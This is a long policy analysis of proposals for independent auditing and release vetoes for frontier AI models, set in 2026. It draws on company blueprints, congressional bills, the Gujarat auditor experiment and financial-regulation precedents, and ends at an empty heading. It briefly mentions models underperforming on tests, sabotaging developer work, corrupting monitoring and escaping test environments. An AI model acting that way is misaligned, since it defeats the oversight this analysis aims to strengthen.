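OpenAI proposes two kinds of examination. Each large developer would hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, including its internal controls. Organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic technical assessments, looking first at how far AI is speeding up its own development, how developers use and monitor their most capable models internally, and how well they protect those models. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asks Congress to direct CAISI to create this field of assessors, and the blueprint would let CAISI fund new assessors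 with grants. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this system would take several years to build, and notes that CAISI would develop the measurements with the companies it was measuring.

Anthropic avoids some of the delay by asking evaluators for an opinion instead of a pass or fail. The developer writes a risk report arguing that its models pose a certain level of risk. The evaluator publishes a review of the report's evidence and reasoning and states any disagreement with its main claims. Like peer review of a scientific paper, this doesn't require an agreed pass mark, so the reviews could begin within six months of a law's passage.

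The drawback is that the conclusion can depend heavily on who the auditor is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the non-profit AVERI, suggests measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they rarely do, a company could gain a lot by choosing its auditor carefully.

### Why a company's own choice of auditor tends to be lenient

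Under Google's plan, developers would contract directly with their auditors, and under OpenAI's they would hire their own auditor for a yearly audit. Such an auditor has a reason to be lenient because the developer decides whether to hire it again, even if the developer never asks for leniency and the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

For example, an auditor might expect $1.2 million in profit from future work for one client. A harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%, an expected loss of $480,000. A lenient report would have a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $2 million in other business, an expected loss of $200,000. The auditor would therefore expect to lose $280,000 less by being lenient. If an outside body assigned auditors to clients, a harsh report would no longer put the future work at risk, and the auditor would do better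 by being honest.

This problem is worse in AI because auditors have few possible clients. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the five or so frontier developers would get about 20% or more of its fees from at least one of them. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI might need a higher limit.

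A non-profit evaluator that takes no money from developers is under similar pressure, because it needs their permission to study the next model. Paying evaluators from a common fund would not remove that pressure unless they also had a right to access the models.

Anthropic's framework addresses this problem most directly. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators would be assigned at random, mainly in high-stakes cases. In other cases the developer would still choose the evaluator.

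### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

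Plants still paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The price was probably this low because some auditors reported readings they never took.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement at a random half of all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate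 quarter earning 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new rules, under which plants neither chose nor paid their auditors, cut such false readings by 80%. The improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones.

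Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power if it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small breaches. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where they exposed a plant to a serious penalty.

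The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. Two years may also be too short a test, because the people repeating the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

The Gujarat result may not apply to AI. A laboratory can test waste water twice and compare both results with a legal limit, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but there are only a handful of specialist AI evaluators, so random assignment could send a developer someone who knows little about biology. Softening a sentence to keep access is also less blatant than inventing a measurement.

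The Gujarat experiment is more worrying for plans that rely on certification. Auditors there were certified and could lose their certification, but they still filed false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors, and 李 reported that SAFA would accredit auditors, but neither measure would change who hires the yearly auditor.

### What the auditor needs to see

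How much access an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer. The table lists the main questions and draws on the kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues describe.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests it promised? | Test logs, release decisions and interviews with staff |
| Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | The model as customers will use it, and enough queries to test it hard |
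| What could happen if the safeguards failed? | A version without the safeguards |
| Does the model perform worse in tests than it could? | Its written reasoning, its internal workings and perhaps permission to train it further |
| Does the company have a riskier model that it hasn't mentioned? | Records of how it used its computing power |
| Could someone steal the model? | Security documents and simulated break-ins |

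Google would give auditors predefined, standardised and focused sets of documents, such as model cards, in which a developer describes a model and its tests. It argues that this would make audits consistent and protect intellectual property. But a model card is the company's own account of what it did, so an auditor who saw nothing else could not answer even the first question in the table. Google could solve this by adding test logs and decision records to the standard set.

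If auditors can see only a fixed set of documents, the company also knows in advance what they won't examine. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an audit can be accurate about what it covers and still mislead. The auditor may examine the flagship product while staff use a less restricted version internally. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test. Or the public service may be secure while the servers that store the model are not. Auditors need some freedom to follow up what they find, and a fixed list would prevent that.

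Anthropic's evaluator would get unredacted reports, access to the most capable models and a right to ask questions, so it could judge whether the company's argument about risk is sound. Without computing records or a right to interview staff, however, it would still have to trust the company's account of which models exist. Under an unusual protection that Anthropic adds, an agency could find a violation if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well.

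The companies have real secrets to protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. An auditor who works for several rivals might also carry ideas between them. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of what they can access.

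However, auditors can answer the questions in the table without taking away a copy of the weights. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who may read confidential material but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. Auditors could work in the AI developer's offices on its monitored computers, with only a few of them seeing the most sensitive files. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software and secure chips that keep the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the developer, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

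Auditors need secrecy as well as developers, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent.

### What evaluators have had so far

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had far less access than the table calls for. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, found that most could only send a model prompts and read its answers. Many had the same access as the public. Developers negotiated confidential contracts and had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. Developers often updated a model later without inviting evaluators back.

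Short deadlines limit how many tests evaluators can run, and so how much they can conclude when none finds a problem. If evaluators make 30 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 10%. After 300 failures that limit falls to about 1%, and after 3,000 to about 0.1%. The difference is important for a model with millions of users.

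There were exceptions. In 2025 METR read an unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, so METR could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it drew on private statements from OpenAI about what the company expected of its future models. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss.

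The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, called external reviews "far from independent" in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Seven months later, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, although it credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits.

Access has improved at some companies since then, as METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic's research shows, although redactions still limited what METR could publish. The employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered would go well beyond what was common in 2025. As long as the offer is voluntary, each company can withdraw it from an evaluator whose report it dislikes.

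### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit so that readers know how much confidence a result deserves. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff really do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
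| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, logs, decision records and interviews | Hidden models and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

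They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 if investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for situations like an agreement between the United States and China in which each side expects the other to cheat.

An auditor who only read Google's standard documents would not reach level 1, because level 1 includes testing the model. Anthropic's evaluator would reach level 1 and get some of the level 2 documents. OpenAI leaves it to CAISI to decide how deep the technical assessments go.

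Brundage and colleagues would insist only at level 3 that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors, though they call for progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. The Gujarat results are a reason to make that change sooner, because having clients pay their auditors corrupted the pollution measurements there, even though measuring pollution is simpler than a level 1 audit of a model.

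### From the draft to the published report

Google would let the company address the findings in a draft audit report and plan corrections before the report became final. This is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. But the final report should record both the fault and the repair. If it left out whatever the company had fixed, the overseer would never learn that the same fault turned up every year.

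Google would also send all final reports to FARO in confidence, to protect intellectual property and keep security findings from people who might misuse them. Google's plan includes no public version. Customers and insurers would have to rely on FARO's account of the results, and outsiders could not tell whether FARO had ignored a bad result.

In its published review, Anthropic's evaluator could not disclose secrets such as a model's architecture, size or cost, but could otherwise write what it liked, including complaints about how the company had behaved during the review. It would also judge whether the company had redacted too much from its own risk report. Under OpenAI's approach, the findings of technical assessments would go to CAISI, while the results of CAISI's own pre-release tests would be public.

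Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The public report would state what the auditor did not examine and why, and if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. This keeps the details confidential without letting a company hide a bad conclusion. The public would still have to trust the auditor about unpublished evidence.

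### Checking the auditors

Listed companies in the United States choose and pay the accountants who audit them. After the collapse of the energy company Enron and other scandals, Congress left that arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accountants. Google cites the PCAOB as one of the models for FARO, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors.

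According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 companies, and most others at least every three years. It selects audits partly at random and partly by risk, and the firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit. If they suspect a fault, they describe it in writing, and the firm may reply before the board decides what to publish.

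A fault in an individual audit can appear in the public report even after the firm has corrected it, although the report does not name the client. Criticism of the firm's overall quality control stays private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Google wants confidentiality and time to make repairs, and only the treatment of quality control criticism is a precedent for that.

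The PCAOB reviewed more than 230 firms and 900 audits in 2024, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. In 39% of those audits, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the figure was 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, since the board looks for risky ones to review, but they are high for a profession with decades of settled standards. AI auditors have few standards and should not expect to do better at first.

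Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes plans by the PCAOB's mostly new board to inspect firms' quality-control systems instead of looking for faults in particular audits. The public may learn less from these inspections, because the law keeps criticism of quality control private when firms respond in time.

PCAOB inspectors work from the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures, and cannot inspect the client's books directly. They can often tell that an auditor did too little work, but not whether the accounts were wrong. In Gujarat, by contrast, the second team measured the pollution again. The Gujarat method suits AI because a second team can run the same tests on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version available.

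### A design that protects secrets, and what it would cost

An audit could be credible without exposing much that a rival could use. An outside body would keep a list of qualified auditors, choose at random from those with the right expertise and no stake in the developer, and pay them from a levy on all the developers it covered. The auditor would have a legal or contractual right to the access each question required, and would examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. The developer could correct errors in the draft and repair security flaws before publication, but the faults would stay in the report. The public would get the conclusions, the level of assurance, any disagreement and a list of what the developer had refused to show. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the work.

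Suppose each of five developers had two moderate audits a year, to match Anthropic's twice-yearly risk reports, and a limited audit for each of three major releases. At $1 million for a moderate audit and $450,000 for a limited one, each developer's audits would cost $3.35 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would bring the total for all five to about $20 million. The estimate for a moderate audit is a minimum, and if one actually cost $3 million, the total would be about $44 million. Even then, each developer's share would average about $9 million, or 0.03% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue. An equal share would be nearly 2% of revenue for a company near the $500 million threshold, but such a company would pay less under a levy based on revenue.

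Qualified auditors would be harder to find than funding. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, more than 100 of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Many other experts hold shares in the companies they would audit and cannot easily sell them while the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would train university researchers as well as let these shareholders do narrow technical work if they disclosed their holdings, but would bar them from leading an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five developers to cover, a government team could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry. However, 李 reported that some of SAFA's planners doubt CAISI has the resources for the testing that frontier models now need.

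This design would catch carelessness and selective reporting better than deliberate concealment. A company could probably hide an entire model, since a moderate audit assumes that the company isn't deceiving the auditor. Ruling out such deception would require the continuous monitoring and complete computing records of a level 3 audit. That would cost several million dollars a year per developer, and the methods were still unproven when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

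## Whether the body can stop a release

When an auditor finds a danger and the developer disputes it, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model in 30 days. On day 20, outside testers report that the model, with its safeguards on, wrote working attack code for a water utility's control system in 3 of 50 attempts. The developer thinks the test system was unrealistically weak and wants to keep its launch date.

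### The disputed model under each company's plan

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI's testers might recommend that a developer sell a model only to vetted customers at first. The developer could publish the finding with its reasons for declining, and release the model on day 30.

A late evaluation would not delay a release, so the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. If four developers submitted models on the same day with a 30-day deadline, and CAISI had two teams that each needed 30 days per model, two models would go on sale untested.

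OpenAI's proposal would give developers a reason to wait for a late result. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so an untested model could lose its government customers. As worded, the ban would not cover the disputed model, because CAISI evaluated it.

In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi expected that if an evaluation came back "flashing red", national security officials would act whether or not a law authorised them to, and the major developers would cooperate. If so, OpenAI's plan would leave the most dangerous cases to informal pressure.

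Under Google's plan, a developer that honestly thought the test unrealistic could sign its attestation to FARO and launch on schedule. FARO might discipline the developer later if an audit contradicted the attestation, but the plan has no step at which FARO can block the release.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer could still release the model on day 30, though the standards body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). If the model failed the compulsory tests that come later, the developer would lose the American market but could presumably use it internally or sell it abroad.

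Anthropic would let a government agency act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on.

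Release of the disputed model would depend on whether the evaluator called the risk significant. The last violation also gives developers a reason to understate danger, since their own candid assessment could count against them.

Anthropic's proposed framework requires regular independent evaluation but does not clearly require one before each release. That makes it looser than the Institute for Security and Technology suggests in likening the proposals to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban it can lead to applies to "further" models. On a literal reading, the developer could start selling the disputed model on day 30, and the agency could then ban the developer's next one. To restrict the disputed model, the agency would have to treat the case as extreme.

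Under Zuckerberg's plan for sharing partly trained models, officials could warn the developer of a model's growing skill at cyberattacks early enough to strengthen the safeguards without delaying the launch. But they would be testing an unfinished model, and the finding on day 20 is about how well the finished safeguards work. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. Zuckerberg told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks reported by Quartz, that a review of 30 or 60 days may not sound long but is "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field.

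### What the government can already do

In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI cybersecurity that set up early government access to some frontier models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* notes that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model before its release, while the final order gives it 30. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing and preclearance, and developers take part voluntarily, so under its terms the developer of the disputed model could keep its launch date.

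In practice the government has been stricter. That same month, it used export controls to freeze Anthropic's models. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that requires approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Zvi quotes, had warned of this in June. Ball thought classified testing could turn into a licensing system that no law had created, and that testing by a civilian agency, mostly in the open, would prevent it. The White House has since given intelligence officials a larger role. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October it put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

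Even if a company keeps a veto out of the law, it may therefore still face one that has no published criteria or deadline. This weakens the case for OpenAI's design, which assumes that developers will keep the release decision if the law leaves it with them.

### Three bills that would let the government block a model

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the proposals differ in what happens if officials do nothing.

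| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval depends on a licence | Yes |
| If officials do nothing | The developer may release the model | The model stays unreleased | The model must still meet the government's standards |

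The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency powers in the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. A provisional order could then hold back the model for up to 45 days, and a final order could hold it back for up to 90 more. The Secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding. Orders could also restrict development and use inside the company.

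The disputed model might never reach that stage. The July version defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Attack code that sometimes works against one poorly secured utility may not cause that much harm. The verifier would also judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but a negative finding would not by itself justify an emergency order.

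Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would require the developer to resolve the dispute before launch. In September, Schiff had favoured placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor (Maloy), goes further. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, so they might have found the problem well before day 0. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of these measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then the Secretary would rely on emergency orders, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and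 immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* presented this as support for outside reviews, but the bill then before Congress also contained the emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary stop OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own blueprint denies CAISI that power. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI accepts a rare emergency stop and objects only to routine approval. OpenAI may instead have wanted the audits and expected to negotiate over the rest of the bill.

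Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would make it harder to stop a release than the FRONTIER Act would. Google and Meta published their plans before the current texts of the three bills came out. Google's attestation could be combined more easily with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than with a licence. Zuckerberg's objection to delay applies most to the MONITOR Act, which makes every covered model wait for approval, and least to the FRONTIER Act, under which most would not have to wait.

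Some critics want more than the FRONTIER Act offers. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. Senate negotiators were already discussing a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026). In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. A federal power to stop a model therefore has supporters in both parties, though no bill has passed.

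### When a delay is worth its cost

Much of the disagreement comes down to a comparison between the harm a review might prevent and the cost of waiting for it. On average, a delay pays when

p × q × H > c × d

Here p is the chance that the model would cause severe harm, q is the chance that the review would prevent it, and H is the size of the harm. On the other side, c is the loss from each day of delay and d is the number of days.

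Suppose a release could cause $100 billion in harm, a review has a 50% chance of preventing it, and each day's delay costs $5 million. A 30-day review then costs $150 million and is worth it only if the chance of harm is above 0.3%. At a 0.1% chance, the review prevents an average of $50 million in harm, and at 1%, it prevents $500 million.

People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about a 30-day review because one thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 1%. They can't settle this from a record of past AI catastrophes, because none exists. The size of the harm matters just as much. For a harm of $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's minimum for property damage, the chance would have to exceed 30% to justify the same wait, so the case for routine reviews depends heavily on the risk of much larger disasters.

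The table keeps the chance of harm at 1% and changes one part of the situation at a time.

| Situation | Average harm prevented | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $500 million | $150 million |
| The company counts only a tenth of the harm | $50 million | $150 million |
| Customers also lose $10 million a day | $500 million | $450 million |
| A foreign rival releases a similar model | $200 million | $300 million |
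| The review adds only five days | $500 million | $25 million |

A company may count only a tenth of the harm a model could cause, because most victims would be strangers and the company cannot pay out more than it owns. It would then release the model unless it put the chance of harm above 3%, but the public would want a review above 0.3%. Between those figures, even a well-informed, rational company would make the wrong choice for everyone else. This is the strongest economic argument for letting someone outside the company stop a release.

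An outside official can make the opposite mistake, because people will blame the official for a disaster but probably not for a medicine that researchers found a month late. An official who ignored customers' losses would hold models back at risks between 0.3% and 0.9%, where a delay would do more harm than good. Zuckerberg argues that the benefits of distributing AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin", which amounts to claiming that delay would do a lot of harm and that the expected harm from release is low.

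The row on foreign competition covers a hypothetical case in which a rival's model reduces the review's chance of preventing harm from 50% to 20%, because an attacker could use that model instead, and lost customers double the daily cost of delay. Together, these assumptions make the delay a mistake even at a 1% risk. The worry about foreign competition is realistic, since Quartz reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had outperformed several American competitors on industry benchmarks.

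Meta's objection about foreign competition is stronger against reviews for misuse than against reviews for loss of control. An attacker can switch to a Chinese model, but a Chinese release doesn't stop an American model from breaking out of its test environment. A review would prevent that escape as often as it would without foreign competition, so competition would weaken the case for review only by making delay more harmful.

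The formula also helps to value a veto separately from a test. The original 50% holds only if the developer acts on every warning. If it ignored two warnings in five, the review would prevent harm only 30% of the time. At a 1% risk, a veto that made the developer comply would be worth an extra $200 million. If officials wrongly held one safe model in ten for another 90 days, the average cost would be about $45 million, well below the veto's value. At a 0.1% risk, the veto would be worth only $20 million, less than the delays would cost.

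Zuckerberg's offer of early access would mainly shorten the delay. Suppose testing during training left only five days of review at the end but prevented harm just 20% of the time because the model was unfinished. At a 0.1% risk, early access would prevent an expected $20 million in harm at a cost of $25 million, while the full 30-day review would cost $100 million more than the harm it prevented. At a 1% risk, early access would have a net benefit of $175 million and the full review $350 million. It would make sense to test every model early and keep the longer review for those with worrying early results.

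### The fear that a president would misuse the power

If the developer of the disputed model had criticised the president, an official who wanted to punish it could call 3 successes in 50 attempts alarming and, a month later, call a friendlier company's 4 in 50 acceptable. The official could also hint that approval would come sooner if the developer's chatbot answered political questions differently.

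This kind of pressure is easier to apply under a licensing system, where an official can hurt a company by leaving its application unanswered, than through an emergency order, which requires the official to act. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the developer had met them or the risk had passed. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

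The same version would make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented a repeat of the export-control freeze, or at least forced officials to give a different reason for it. A formal, limited power could therefore leave companies less exposed to political pressure than they are now.

Anthropic's June framework includes court enforcement and equal treatment of equally capable models. It would also let legislators restrict the agency to acting on the four listed violations, so it could never act on its own view of the risk. Equal treatment would help the developer in the example only if the developer could see its rival's test results or the reasons for approving them.

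In October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and it took these protections much further. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

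The leaked bill was also weaker than the June framework in other ways. Anthropic had suggested in June that the government might license or rate evaluators, but the bill would let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin argued that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Hashim did find that the bill handled security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

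Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after the June freeze, but the bill would give the same protection to a reckless developer. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

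### Forms a compromise could take

Several plans start with voluntary review and make it compulsory later. Hassabis would do this for the whole system, and Anthropic says legislators could begin with lighter enforcement and reconsider as models improve. This gives the testers time to learn. But the compulsory stage may never arrive, because companies used to voluntary review would have to accept a stricter rule. A law could prevent this by setting the date or the model capability at which review becomes compulsory. The SAFE AI Act introduces the emergency power first and routine tests later, which protects against the worst cases while the government hires evaluators.

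Fixed deadlines address the complaint about delay, but the law must also specify what happens if the evaluator misses one. OpenAI would let the developer release the model, which gives the developer little reason to help a slow evaluator. If the review period began only after the developer had handed over the model and the necessary documents, the developer would gain nothing by delaying the handover. Congress would still have to fund enough evaluators, or the deadline's main effect would be to let developers release untested models.

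A list of permitted grounds makes political misuse harder, but a list that is too short prevents the agency from acting when it should. Under Anthropic's strictest option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If intelligence officers learned that a group planned to attack a hospital with the disputed model, the agency could do nothing unless the model's evaluation had found a significant risk or revealed another listed violation. The FRONTIER Act's Secretary could use such information, but only if the danger was imminent and large enough.

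Legislators could also leave the decision to a court. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the draft that Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte released in June would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. A president would find it harder to pressure a judge than an official. But if the attorney general sued over the disputed model on day 22 and the court took 20 days, the ruling would come 12 days after the launch, too late for an open-weight model. For imminent risks, Anthropic's June framework suggests that the agency's restriction take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it.

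These pieces could be combined by having the body test each model during training and receive the finished version at least ten days before launch. If it raised no objection, the developer could release the model. A written warning on a listed ground would hold the model for up to 45 days, and only a court could extend the hold. At the earlier figure of $5 million a day, the average cost would be at most $72.5 million if one model in ten received a warning and stayed on hold for the full period. That is less than half the cost of making every model wait 30 days, and it would be worth paying at any risk above about 0.15% if the shorter review still prevented harm half the time.

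A warning on day 20 would postpone the disputed model's launch to day 65 at the latest, unless a court ordered a longer hold. The developer could spend that time showing the test was unrealistic, or fix the safeguards and launch sooner.

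## Whether government, industry or both should run the body

Whether a company will accept an oversight body's power depends partly on who runs the body. A developer might let a panel of engineers hold back its model but refuse the same power to a president's appointee, while a voter could easily prefer the appointee. Companies and officials considered four arrangements in 2026.

| | Government agency | Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Industry body alone | One company's board |
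|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The Commerce Department regulator in the bills before Congress | FINRA; Google's FARO | SAFA | Meta's independent directors |
| Who chooses its leaders | The president or a Cabinet secretary | Members elect part of the board; the rest must be independent of the industry | The founding companies | The company's shareholders |
| Who pays | Usually taxpayers | The industry | The industry | The company |
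| Who approves its rules | The agency, subject to the courts | The supervising agency | Its own board | The company's board |
| Who can punish | The agency or a court | The organisation, with appeals to the agency and then the courts | The body, as far as members have agreed | The board, by refusing a release |

### How FINRA and NERC get companies to obey

Supporters of a supervised self-regulatory organisation usually point to FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA uses fees from its members to write and enforce the rules for brokerages, license their staff, watch the markets for manipulation and resolve disputes.

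Suppose some brokers steer retired customers into risky funds that pay high commissions. FINRA's staff draft a rule limiting those commissions, and its board votes on it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors on that board and 10 from the industry. The rule takes effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves it, because American courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

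FINRA's examiners then inspect a firm and conclude that it has broken the rule. If the firm disagrees, it can contest the finding within FINRA, then appeal to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If it loses, FINRA can fine or expel it. Nearly all brokerages that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. If membership were voluntary, a firm facing a large fine could leave instead of paying.

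The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid. It writes reliability standards that bind power companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular problem, but Thomas points out that it cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. A NERC committee of technical experts from the industry can also warn its board directly about new risks.

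NERC's standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint investigation found that companies had violated several of the standards, and Congress made them compulsory in 2005. This precedent partly supports Hassabis's plan to begin with voluntary review and make it compulsory later. But the standards had been voluntary for decades, and Congress made them compulsory only after the blackout.

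### How well FINRA polices its members

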